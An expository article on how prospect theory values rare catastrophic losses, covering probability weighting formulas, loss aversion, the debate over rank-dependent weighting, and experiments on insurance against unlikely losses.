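# Prospect theory and rare catastrophes: probability weighting, the value of large losses, and loss aversion

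## How prospect theory values a risky choice

Prospect theory is a theory of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set it out in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It is a descriptive theory, meant to predict the choices people make, rational or not. In *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*, the decision theorist Peter Wakker (2025) ranks it as the leading empirical theory of decision under risk since 1992.

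The choices prospect theory covers include those about catastrophic low-probability risks, such as decisions about flood insurance or earthquake protection. In these choices, the possible loss is ruinous or very large for those who bear it, and its probability is small, typically below 1 in 100 and often far below.

### Expected utility

Prospect theory grew out of the failures of an older account, expected utility, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. A person who follows it assigns a utility u to each possible outcome, usually a level of wealth, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability p, and adds the products:

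EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

A household with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 this year has an expected loss of 100, so the fair premium, which equals the expected loss, is also 100. Economists usually assume that each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, which makes people risk averse. If the household owns 150,000 and its utility is the logarithm of wealth, it will pay up to about 165 for full cover. Any risk-averse household facing this risk would pay at least 100. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) note in *Probability Weighting Functions* that a risk-averse person who can buy insurance at the fair premium without transaction costs insures fully, however small the probability of loss.

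This formula does not distort probabilities, so cutting the chance of a loss from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds exactly as much expected utility as cutting it from 502 in 1,000 to 501 in 1,000. People do not choose this way, as shown by a pair of problems from the 1979 paper, which al-Nowaihi and Dhami retell. In the first, 80% of 95 subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If u(0) = 0, the first majority choice requires u(3,000) to be larger than 0.8 × u(4,000) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function can fit both.

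### Gains, losses and decision weights

In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people see outcomes as gains and losses relative to a reference point, often the status quo. They multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight that can differ from the outcome's probability.

The value function v turns a gain or loss into subjective value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it this form:

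v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

Exponents below 1 make each further unit of gain or loss matter less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. For losses, this reverses the usual assumption in expected utility theory that each further unit lost hurts more because the person is getting poorer. The loss-aversion coefficient λ (lambda) measures how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size, with λ = 1 meaning that they count equally.

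The probability weighting function w turns a stated probability into a weight, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Tversky and Kahneman argued that diminishing sensitivity applies to chances too, with impossibility and certainty as the two boundaries. Adding 0.1 to the chance of winning a prize has more impact when it lifts the chance from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 1, than when it lifts it from 0.3 to 0.4. The resulting curve is steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, so that small probabilities receive more weight than their size (overweighting) and moderate and large ones receive less. Their formula has one parameter:

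w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here γ (gamma) is likelihood sensitivity. The formula returns p itself when γ is 1, and lower values of γ bend the curve more. Gains and losses each have their own γ, and so their own curve, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses.

For a gamble with a single non-zero outcome x, the overall value is w(p)v(x). A mixed gamble, which can end in either a gain x with probability p or a loss y with probability q, is worth w⁺(p)v(x) + w⁻(q)v(y). When both outcomes are losses, and x is the worse one, the value is

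V = w⁻(p)v(x) + [w⁻(p + q) − w⁻(p)]v(y)

The worse loss takes its weight first, and the milder loss receives whatever its probability adds.

To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble beside a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, more finely spaced series narrowed down the certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student found exactly as good as the gamble. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, and a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Many later applications take these values as given.

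With them, the weight of a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss is about 0.0084, more than eight times the probability. The value of losing 100,000 is about −56,500, so the value of the risk is about −476. A sure loss of 439 has the same value, so the household would pay at most 439 for full cover, over four times the fair premium. (If the household counts the premium as a loss, λ multiplies both the value of the premium and the value of the risk, and cancels out.) Overweighting raises this maximum premium, and diminishing sensitivity lowers it. The maximum would be about 840 with overweighting alone, when v is a straight line, and 39 with diminishing sensitivity alone, when probabilities are undistorted.

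The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, though. The largest sum in the experiment was $400 and the lowest probability was 1 in 100, which only two of the 28 loss gambles used. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the expected loss, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the expected loss. These two results give little support for any curve at 1 in 100, and even less at 1 in 1,000.

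The stakes were also hypothetical, since each student received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by pointing to studies in which paid and unpaid subjects chose much alike, and to an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing. Students in that experiment could earn about three times their monthly income in a session, yet they still priced a 5% chance of a prize at an average of three times its expected value. This is good evidence that people still overweight small probabilities when payments are large, but nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything.

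### Why the 1979 version needed repair

The 1979 and 1992 versions of prospect theory use the same expression, w(p)v(x), for a single possible loss. They differ for gambles with three or more outcomes, because in 1979 Kahneman and Tversky weighted each outcome's probability separately.

Suppose the household could replace its 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 with ten possible losses of 99,000, 99,100 and so on up to 99,900, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The swap is an improvement, because the total chance of a loss is the same and every possible loss is smaller. But weighting each probability separately reverses the ranking. On the 1992 curve, a chance of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of about 0.0017, so the ten losses have a total weight of 0.017, double the 0.0084 for the single loss. A household that chose by this rule would keep the worse risk, which decision theorists call a violation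 of stochastic dominance.

The error becomes absurd when a lottery has many outcomes. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) considers a lottery with 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 99 are prizes slightly above 1 and one is zero. Weighting each outcome's probability separately with the 1992 parameters gives a certainty equivalent of 6.9, more than six times the largest prize.

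Kahneman and Tversky knew in 1979 that their formula could recommend an option that was clearly worse than another. They assumed that people first edit their options and discard any that are transparently worse, which prevents the bad choice but leaves the formula uncorrected. In 1982 John Quiggin corrected it by weighting cumulative probabilities, the chance of getting a given outcome or anything better. His theory, rank-dependent utility, has no reference point and does not treat losses separately. Tversky and Kahneman then applied cumulative weighting to gains and losses separately to create cumulative prospect theory.

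For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome. If Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as badly as loss i, and Pᵢ₋₁ the probability of doing strictly worse, the weight of loss i is

πᵢ = w⁻(Pᵢ) − w⁻(Pᵢ₋₁)

For gains, the calculation starts from the best outcome and uses the chance of doing at least as well. The value of the gamble is the sum of the products πᵢv(xᵢ). In the household's swap, the ten weights now add up to w⁻(0.001), the same 0.0084 as before. Since each loss is a little smaller, the swap correctly comes out as a slight improvement.

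Under this rule an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability, and the worst possible outcome is overweighted most. Suppose the household faces a separate 1 in 100 chance of losing 10,000, in addition to the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000. The weight of the larger loss is still 8.4 times its probability. The weight of the smaller loss is w⁻(0.011) − w⁻(0.001), or about 0.034, which is 3.4 times its probability.

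Researchers disagree about whether people weight outcomes by rank. In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) measured how relative weights shifted when the ranking of payoffs changed, and found no sign of even modest sensitivity. Wakker replies that the payoff differences were so small, and the choices so many and so complex, that subjects fell back on rules of thumb. Wakker has a stake in the theory because he contributed to the mathematics of the 1992 paper. He also lists 59 published findings that contradict prospect theory, but defends it on the grounds that more findings support it. Bernheim and Sprenger tested only gains. Their result, if it holds, would undermine predictions for gambles with several outcomes but would not affect those for the household's single loss.

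### The fourfold pattern

Weighting and value together imply that people's attitude to risk changes with the size of the probability and with the sign of the outcome. A person is risk averse when they prefer the expected value for sure to the gamble itself, and risk seeking when they prefer the gamble. The median answers of Tversky and Kahneman's students show all four combinations:

| | Gain of $100 | Loss of $100 |
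|---|---|---|
| 5% chance | As good as a sure $14: risk seeking | As bad as a sure loss of $8: risk averse |
| 95% chance | As good as a sure $78: risk averse | As bad as a sure loss of $84: risk seeking |

The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. Their choices about losses were risk averse 80% of the time at probabilities of 10% or less, and risk seeking 87% of the time at probabilities of 50% or more. Expected utility theory with the usual utility function implies risk aversion in every case, so it cannot explain buying lottery tickets or gambling to escape a probable loss.

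Catastrophe belongs in the cell for unlikely losses, where the theory predicts caution. People should pay more than the fair premium to remove a small chance of a large loss, and the household's 439 is an example. Tversky and Kahneman made this prediction only "provided the outcomes are not extreme", because diminishing sensitivity makes each additional unit of loss matter less, which works against the overweighting of the small probability.

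### What the theory leaves to measurement

Prospect theory can predict more or less caution about a rare disaster, depending on the values of its parameters. The 1992 experiment measured those values using gambles very different from rare disasters.

It is unclear how much weight people give to very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman judged their weighting formula a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Below 0.05, they expected the weights to follow no regular curve, because people may greatly overweight a tiny chance or neglect it altogether. A household that neglects a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss will pay nothing to insure against it.

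Another is how people value a loss of 100,000, 250 times the largest sum in the experiment. The prediction depends on the exponent β. With the weight held at 0.0084, the most the household would pay falls from 439 at β = 0.88 to 100 at about 0.69, and to 35 at 0.6. If curvature were moderately stronger for huge losses, the theory would therefore predict that the household refuses insurance at a fair price instead of buying it.

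The remaining unknown is the size of λ, the loss aversion coefficient. It does not affect a choice between a sure loss and a possible one, but it matters a great deal when accepting a danger also brings a benefit, such as a cheaper house on a flood plain. The estimate of 2.25 is based on even-chance gambles in which the students could lose at most $150.

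## How much weight small probabilities get

Researchers use several formulas, including Tversky and Kahneman's, to describe how people weight probabilities. The formulas give nearly the same weight to a 1 in 100 chance, but their weights for a 1 in a million chance differ by a factor of about thirty. Most experiments use probabilities of 1% or more, so the weights for rarer disasters are extrapolated and depend heavily on the choice of formula.

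### The main formulas

The *linear in log odds* formula works with the odds of an event, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 1 in 100 chance has odds of 1 to 99. The formula is

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

Taking logarithms of the odds turns it into a straight line:

ln[w(p) / (1 − w(p))] = γ ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln δ

Likelihood sensitivity, γ, is the slope of this line. A γ below 1 pulls all odds towards even odds, which raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Elevation, δ, sets the height of the line, so a higher δ raises every weight. For losses, w is the weight on the worse outcome, so a δ above 1 describes a pessimist. When both parameters are 1, weights equal probabilities.

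The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another formula in 1998, in a version with one parameter and a version with two. The one-parameter version is

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^γ]

Here too, a lower γ bends the curve more. Whatever the value of γ, weight equals probability at 1/e, or about 0.37. If γ is below 1, smaller chances receive more weight than their size and larger chances receive less. The two-parameter version adds elevation, which moves the crossing point:

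w(p) = exp[−(1/δ)(−ln p)^γ]

Tversky and Kahneman's formula has no elevation parameter, so γ alone determines both how much the curve bends and how high it lies.

Prelec's weighting formula was the first to be derived from a condition on choices. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami give a simple version of the condition. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning a prize only if two successive 50% chances both come up and having a single 15% chance of the same prize. The person must then stay indifferent when all the probabilities are squared or cubed, so two successive 25% chances must be as good as a single chance of about 2%. Anyone whose choices always satisfy this condition weights probabilities by Prelec's formula. The derivation is a reason to prefer the formula only where the condition holds, and evidence from chances of 50% or 25% does not show that it holds at 1 in a million.

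### What the studies measured

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pools 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. About 35% of the estimates use Tversky and Kahneman's formula, 40% use one of Prelec's, and 25% use the linear-in-log-odds formula. The pooling gives precise estimates more influence and pulls imprecise outliers towards the average.

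Mean likelihood sensitivity is 0.68, with a 95% credible interval of 0.66 to 0.70. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true average lies in that range. Mean elevation is 0.98 (0.95 to 1.02), so the average curve is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. Of the original sensitivity estimates, 7.7% were above 1, which would mean that people underweight small probabilities. These estimates tended to be imprecise, and the pooled model moves all of them below 1.

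Imai and colleagues found little difference between the weighting of gains and losses. Elevation is about the same for both, but sensitivity may be slightly higher for losses. Among estimates that cover both, it was higher for losses in 136 cases and lower in 50. People therefore seem to distort the chances of losses a little less, like the students Tversky and Kahneman tested.

The meta-analysis also covers the curvature of the value function, which matters because a flatter value function offsets overweighting. The average exponents are 0.67 for gains (α) and 0.71 for losses (β), well below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for both. With a sensitivity of 0.68 in Tversky and Kahneman's formula and a β of 0.71, the household that faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 would pay at most about 130 for full cover. The fair premium is 100, and the maximum under the 1992 parameters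 is 439. However, studies disagree even about the direction of the curve. About a quarter of the estimates for losses have an exponent above 1, meaning each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before.

The strongest predictor of a study's results is how the experimenters ask the question. Some offer one choice at a time between two gambles. Others use a choice list, in which the subject compares one gamble with a series of sure amounts. Studies that use choice lists report a sensitivity 0.17 lower, on average, than studies that use single choices. Studies that use hypothetical money report a sensitivity 0.11 lower than those that use real money. Tversky and Kahneman used both choice lists and hypothetical money.

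A difference of 0.17 in sensitivity matters more for rarer events. Under the linear in log odds formula, lowering sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.51 doubles the weight of a 1 in 100 chance and multiplies the weight of a 1 in a million chance by ten. Prospect theory rules out such an effect of format because it assumes procedure invariance, meaning that a measured preference does not depend on how it is measured. The studies being compared also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone cannot establish the cause. But Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Ranoua Bouchouicha and colleagues that gave people the same choices in both formats, and its results suggest that the format itself causes the difference.

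In a 30-country experiment published in 2019, Olivier L'Haridon and Ferdinand Vieider found that people in every country became less willing to gamble for a prize as the probability of winning rose, which is the pattern a sensitivity below 1 predicts. Choices about losses showed the reverse pattern, though less regularly. In the meta-analysis, sensitivity is 0.09 higher in North American studies than in European ones, while sensitivity in studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America does not differ clearly from the European level. Elevation is 0.32 higher in African studies. Europe supplied about 60% of the estimates and university students about 80%, so the averages are a weak guide to how homeowners on a flood plain weight probabilities.

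Most of the variation between studies remains unexplained. Imai and colleagues accounted for each study's method, formula, subjects, rewards, location and other features, but explained only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity and 20.9% in elevation. The method of asking explains roughly 8% of the total variation in sensitivity, about a third of the explained part. Some of the rest may come from how people process numbers rather than from stable preferences.

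The same model gives a 99.2% probability that a new study would find sensitivity below 1, but the range of likely values is wide, and knowing the study's design barely narrows it. A forecaster can therefore be confident that the next group of subjects will overweight small probabilities of the size usually tested in experiments, but can't be confident about how much.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in a million

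The table shows each formula's weights at a sensitivity of 0.68 and, for formulas with an elevation parameter, an elevation of 0.98.

| Probability | Tversky-Kahneman | Linear in log odds | Prelec, one parameter | Prelec, two parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0089 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.011 | 0.0099 |
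| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.0026 | 0.0023 |

At a probability of 1 in 100, the highest weight any of the weighting functions gives is less than one and a half times the lowest, but at 1 in a million, the one-parameter Prelec function gives about thirty times as much weight as the Tversky-Kahneman or linear-in-log-odds function.

The gap comes from how the formulas behave near zero. When p is tiny, (1 − p)^γ is almost 1. The Tversky-Kahneman weight is then close to p^γ and the linear in log odds weight is close to δp^γ. Dividing by p gives the degree of overweighting:

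w(p)/p ≈ p^(γ−1) for Tversky-Kahneman, and δp^(γ−1) for linear in log odds

Since γ is below 1, the ratio of decision weight to probability grows without limit as p approaches zero. When γ is 0.68, each tenfold fall in probability cuts the weight by a factor of only 4.8, so the ratio roughly doubles. It rises from 4 at a probability of 1 in 100 to about 83 at 1 in a million.

For one-parameter Prelec, let L stand for −ln p, which grows as p shrinks. The ratio is

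w(p)/p = exp(L − L^γ)

L^γ grows more slowly than L, so the ratio of weight to probability also rises without limit as the probability falls, and it rises much faster. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the weight by a factor of 2.5, while going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cuts it by a factor of only 2. At 1 in a million, the weight is about 2,600 times the probability.

Prelec considered the infinite limit a merit because it reflects the difference in kind between an impossible event and an improbable one. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami consider it a fault of all the standard formulas because people often ignore very small chances.

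The choice of formula can decide whether the theory predicts a modest premium or an enormous one. The household's maximum premium is w(p)^(1/β) times the loss and its fair premium is p times the loss, so the maximum is w(p)^(1/β)/p times the fair premium, whatever the size of the loss. With a β of 0.71 and a 1 in a million chance of loss, this ratio is a little under 2 for the Tversky-Kahneman and linear in log odds formulas, and about 225 for the one-parameter Prelec formula.

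Even the modest prediction depends on how γ compares with β. For tiny probabilities on the Tversky-Kahneman curve, the maximum premium is approximately p^(γ/β − 1) times the fair premium. If γ is below β, this multiple grows as the probability shrinks. If γ is above β, the multiple shrinks towards zero, and the household will refuse insurance even with a large subsidy once the chance of loss is small enough. The meta-analysis averages for γ and β are 0.68 and 0.71, and their credible intervals overlap, so these formulas cannot settle whether an average person over-insures or under-insures against the rarest losses.

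Differences between studies widen the range further. The middle half of the original estimates of sensitivity runs from 0.55 to 0.83. Across that range, the linear in log odds and one-parameter Prelec functions together give weights between about 0.02 and 0.10 for a 1 in 100 chance. For a 1 in a million chance, the weights run from 0.00001 to 0.014, more than a thousandfold difference.

Elevation also matters, but how much depends on the formula. The middle half of elevation estimates runs from 0.83 to 1.23. With sensitivity at 0.68, moving from the lower estimate to the higher raises the linear in log odds weight of a 1 in a million chance by about half, but multiplies the two-parameter Prelec weight by ten. A small difference in pessimism that hardly shows in an ordinary experiment could therefore greatly change the predicted response to a catastrophe.

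### How low the experiments go

Experiments with very small probabilities could show which curve is right, but they are rare. Imai and colleagues note that the linear in log odds and two-parameter Prelec curves can be told apart only at extreme probabilities, which researchers seldom include "for practical reasons". One difficulty is that few people can price such gambles finely enough. If value is proportional to money, a 1 in a million chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of less than one cent on the Tversky-Kahneman curve, and 26 cents on the one-parameter Prelec curve. Raising the loss to $1 million would make the answers easier to tell apart, but experimenters can't make subjects pay that much.

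The evidence is inconsistent even at a probability of 1 in 100. Tversky and Kahneman used two loss gambles at that probability, and with a β of 0.71, the median answers imply a weight of 0.05 for one and 0.09 for the other. These two estimates of the same weight differ by more than the formulas do.

The lowest probability tested in the 1979 paper was 1 in 1,000. Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between a sure loss of 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, and 83% took the sure loss. This is direct evidence of caution about an unlikely loss, although the money was hypothetical. But preferring the sure loss implies only that the weight of a 1 in 1,000 chance is above 0.001^β, which is 0.0074 at a β of 0.71. Every curve in the table gives a weight above that, from 0.0089 to 0.024, so the result does not help to choose between them.

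Al-Nowaihi and Dhami quote a 2006 comparison by Stott in which the version of cumulative prospect theory that best predicted choices used Prelec's one-parameter curve. But a good fit at ordinary probabilities is weak support for that curve at 1 in a million, where its weights are thirty times those of its rivals. All of the curves overweight small probabilities, while some evidence from insurance suggests that people underweight them. In experiments that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1978, purchases of insurance dropped sharply once the probability of loss fell below a certain point.

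### Whether weight depends on rank

So far the household has faced only one possible loss, but a flood can cause anything from light damage to total destruction. To predict how people treat such a risk, a theory needs a rule for dividing weight among the possible losses. Cumulative prospect theory divides it according to how the losses rank in severity, and Bernheim and Sprenger tested whether people do this.

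In Bernheim and Sprenger's main experiment, subjects considered lotteries with three prizes: $24 with a 30% chance, $18, and X. The experimenters added $5 to the $24 prize and measured how much they could take off the $18 prize before the subject preferred the original lottery. The larger this *equalizing reduction*, the more weight the subject gives to the $24 prize relative to the $18 prize. They then varied X. The $24 prize ranked second when X was $30 or more and first when X was between $19 and $23.

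Suppose X has a 40% chance. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for gains, the $24 prize has a weight of w(0.3), or 0.32, when it ranks first and w(0.7) − w(0.4), or 0.16, when it ranks second. The subject should therefore give up nearly twice as much of the $18 prize when the $24 prize ranks first. Across all the lotteries in the experiment, the standard parameters implied that the equalizing reduction would fall by 22% to 46% when X overtook the $24 prize. The actual changes were between −3% and +3%, and Bernheim and Sprenger could rule out changes above 7% with 95% confidence.

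Cumulative prospect theory can explain this result only if the weighting function is straight, so that an outcome gets the same weight at every rank. But when Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities and kept the ranks the same, the same subjects' answers implied a curved function. Its average slope was about 19% lower between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. The theory therefore cannot explain both results with one weighting function.

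Defenders of the theory attribute the result to subjects' rules of thumb. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, point out that each subject answered 980 questions, most of them about nearly identical lotteries. X was the same in both options and always appeared in the left-hand column, so subjects could save effort by ignoring it, which would hide any effect of rank. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Weber and Kirsner, who found that rank did matter when subjects priced lotteries instead of choosing between them.

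Bernheim and Sprenger had already run a smaller experiment in which X differed between the options, and again found no effect of rank. In a larger replication, *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (2022), Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger recruited 697 people online and divided them among seven versions of the test. They explained the probabilities with pictures and practice draws, cut the number of decisions to nine in most versions, and multiplied the prizes by 4 or 16 in some. Across all seven versions, the estimated effect of rank on the weight of the middle-sized prize was about 1%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Fatigue and poor understanding are therefore unlikely to explain the original result.

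Wakker objects that people's motivation to choose carefully depends on the difference between the options, not on the size of the prizes. Most versions of the replication kept this difference at $5. Only one version with real payments raised it, to $20, and Wakker sees a possible effect of rank there. But in that version the prize had about 14% less weight when it ranked first than when it ranked second, whereas prospect theory predicts that it would have considerably more. The estimate is also only about two standard errors from zero, in one version out of seven, so it may be due to chance.

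Other experiments give the theory mixed support. Wakker prefers a 2007 study by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg, which used larger payoff differences and mostly supported rank dependence. But Wakker (2024) acknowledges in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* that two of the 2007 study's six tests violated cumulative prospect theory. Michael Birnbaum and colleagues have repeatedly found that an outcome's weight falls when it moves from the middle to an extreme rank, which Wakker considers a more serious problem for the theory than finding no effect of rank. Even if Bernheim and Sprenger's first experiment was as flawed as their critics believe, the evidence does not establish that people weight outcomes by rank as the theory requires.

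As an alternative, Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight each outcome's probability separately and also dislike lotteries with many outcomes. In a further experiment, they replaced one prize with two slightly different prizes, each half as likely, and found that subjects valued the lottery less. But of the studies in Wakker's review of the literature, nine mainly found a preference for more outcomes, three mainly found an aversion to them, and five found about as much of each.

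Weighting each outcome separately also brings back the flaw that cumulative weighting was meant to remove, and the flaw is worse for tiny probabilities. If someone divides the household's loss into a thousand slightly different possible losses, each with a chance of 1 in a million, the total weight on the Tversky-Kahneman curve rises from 0.009 to 0.083 at a sensitivity of 0.68. On the one-parameter Prelec curve it rises from 0.024 to about 2.6, more than the weight of 1 given to a certain loss. The predicted premium would therefore depend on how finely someone describes the damage. An aversion to many outcomes would add to the problem, because the household would dislike the divided risk even more.

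Weighting by rank avoids this absurdity. That is a good reason to use it in calculations, but it isn't evidence that people divide weight that way among rare losses. Every prize in the main experiment and its replication had at least a 1 in 10 chance, so applying either side's conclusions to a flood with a 1 in 1,000 chance is another extrapolation.

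## When a very small probability is treated as zero

At the usual parameter values, every standard weighting formula overweights very small probabilities. But Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that highly unlikely events are "either ignored or overweighted". Al-Nowaihi and Dhami quote this passage as the starting point for their own theory.

### The editing stage

In the editing stage of the 1979 theory, people simplify their options, for example by dropping extremely improbable outcomes. A household that drops the possibility of a flood at this stage never weights it, so the size of the potential loss doesn't affect its decision.

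Kahneman and Tversky also suggested that there may be a smallest weight that people can give an event, if they give it any weight at all. They drew their weighting curve with a gap at each end, so that at the low end the weight jumps from zero to some minimum. They did not specify where the jump occurs, and although their theory allows people either to ignore a very unlikely event or to overweight it, it does not predict who will do which.

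Tversky and Kahneman dropped the editing stage in 1992 because cumulative weighting already eliminates clearly worse options. They kept an initial framing stage but acknowledged that there was no formal theory of framing. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami argue that cumulative weighting also required a continuous weighting curve, which ruled out the earlier gaps. Tversky and Kahneman's formula cannot produce the neglect of very small probabilities that they warned about, because it gives every probability above zero a weight above zero.

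### Do people insure against unlikely losses?

The best-known experimental evidence of neglect comes from *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977), which used a game with imaginary urns to study insurance. In the main version, each urn held 1,000 balls, and a player who drew a blue one lost points. One urn had a single blue ball and a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls and a loss of 4 points. Every urn had an expected loss of one point and an insurance premium of one point. People bought more insurance against the likely small losses than against the unlikely large ones.

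Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations. One was diminishing sensitivity to losses, and the other was a threshold probability below which people refuse to protect themselves at all. Diminishing sensitivity alone would lead a consistent player to refuse insurance for every urn, because a sure loss of one point would always be worse than the gamble. A threshold can explain why players insured against some losses and not others.

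In Kunreuther and colleagues' 1978 experiments, subjects also faced losses that were larger the less likely they were, so that the expected loss stayed the same. Insurance was priced below, at or above the expected loss, and purchases dropped sharply at low probabilities in all three cases. The drop at prices below the expected loss is the most informative, because anyone who values an unlikely loss at its expected value or more should buy insurance at such a price.

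Later experiments weakened the case for neglect. *Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1980) used much the same decisions as Slovic and colleagues but stated the losses in money instead of points, and got the opposite result. Hershey and Schoemaker also found that people were more cautious when a problem mentioned insurance than when it presented the same numbers as a gamble. In 1994 Henri Loubergé and Jean-François Outreville compared two layouts of one questionnaire. When they presented the decisions separately and in mixed order, people preferred to insure against the unlikely large losses. When they grouped the decisions by probability, as Slovic and colleagues had, between 40% and 60% insured against each loss, with no clear trend.

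Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure*, kept the grouped layout but replaced the urns with the average number of losses per thousand and the points with money. The 118 students in Vienna who answered the questionnaire preferred to insure against the unlikely losses. The table shows their choices at the fair premium of 100, next to the highest premium that prospect theory predicts with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters.

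| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Students who insured | Predicted maximum premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% | 439 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 59.0% | 303 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 57.3% | 255 |
| 50 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 41.9% | 165 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 134 |
| 250 in 1,000 | 400 | 28.2% | 99 |

The students' choices follow the order the theory predicts, with no sudden drop at low probabilities. Even so, about 40% turned down fair insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000, the same risk the household faces. The theory predicts that a person with the 1992 parameters would readily accept this insurance.

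Theil pooled this survey with three earlier groups, 491 people in total, and concluded that the original preference for insuring against likely losses was an artefact of the urns and points. The four groups came from different countries and laboratories, so comparing them cannot prove this conclusion. Still, the original result is weak evidence of a general human tendency, because it reverses when experimenters replace points with money.

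Unlike these questionnaires, the experiment by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) made subjects pay for losses with real money. Subjects first earned money in a quiz, and all but one earned the maximum of $60. They then decided whether to buy insurance in each of 18 gambles, knowing that one gamble, picked at random, would count and that any loss would come out of their quiz money. When the expected loss and the insurer's markup were held constant, subjects bought more insurance against less likely losses.

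At least in this experiment, then, people did not neglect small probabilities when the losses were real. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout inferred that low probability cannot be the only reason when people fail to insure against catastrophes outside the laboratory. However, the subjects could lose no more than $60, which they had just earned. The experimenters also presented each risk and asked for a decision, so nobody could overlook it as a homeowner might.

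### Two groups and a misleading average

When people name their own price for insurance, their responses to an unlikely loss can split in two. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had subjects bid for insurance against a real loss of $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, some people bid zero and others bid much more than the expected loss. The same split appeared in a second experiment with a $40 loss at a 1% probability, and it persisted over 50 rounds.

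People can learn little about the right price from 50 rounds with a 1% risk of loss. If the rounds are independent, the chance of never suffering the loss is about 60%. Someone who bids zero will usually save money, and someone who bids too much will seldom see clear evidence of it.

A single weighting curve fitted to such bids can fail to describe any of the subjects. Suppose half the subjects bid nothing to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40, and the other half bid $2. The average bid is $1, or 2.5 times the expected loss of 40 cents. If value is proportional to money, this average implies a weight of 0.025, but half the subjects have a weight of zero and the other half 0.05. Half the subjects will buy insurance whether it costs 50 cents or $1.50, but the average curve predicts that everyone will buy it at 50 cents and nobody will at $1.50.

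Using the median does not solve the problem. If 12 of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students had ignored a 1% chance of loss, the median answer would have been the lowest amount given by the other 13. If 13 had ignored it, the median would have been zero. A small change in the number of people who neglect a risk can therefore change the prediction from caution to complete indifference.

The split also appears at higher stakes and lower probabilities. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an experiment with large sums of real money and very small probabilities of loss. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay and the others offered more.

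Surveys of homeowners suggest that people who neglect rare risks may be a minority. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine a house in a flood-prone area and state how much they would pay to insure against €60,000 of flood damage. The annual chance of a flood began at 1 in 10,000 and rose in nine steps to 95%. Seventy-five percent were willing to pay something at 1 in 10,000, another 13% first agreed to pay at 1 in 1,000, and 6% refused at every probability.

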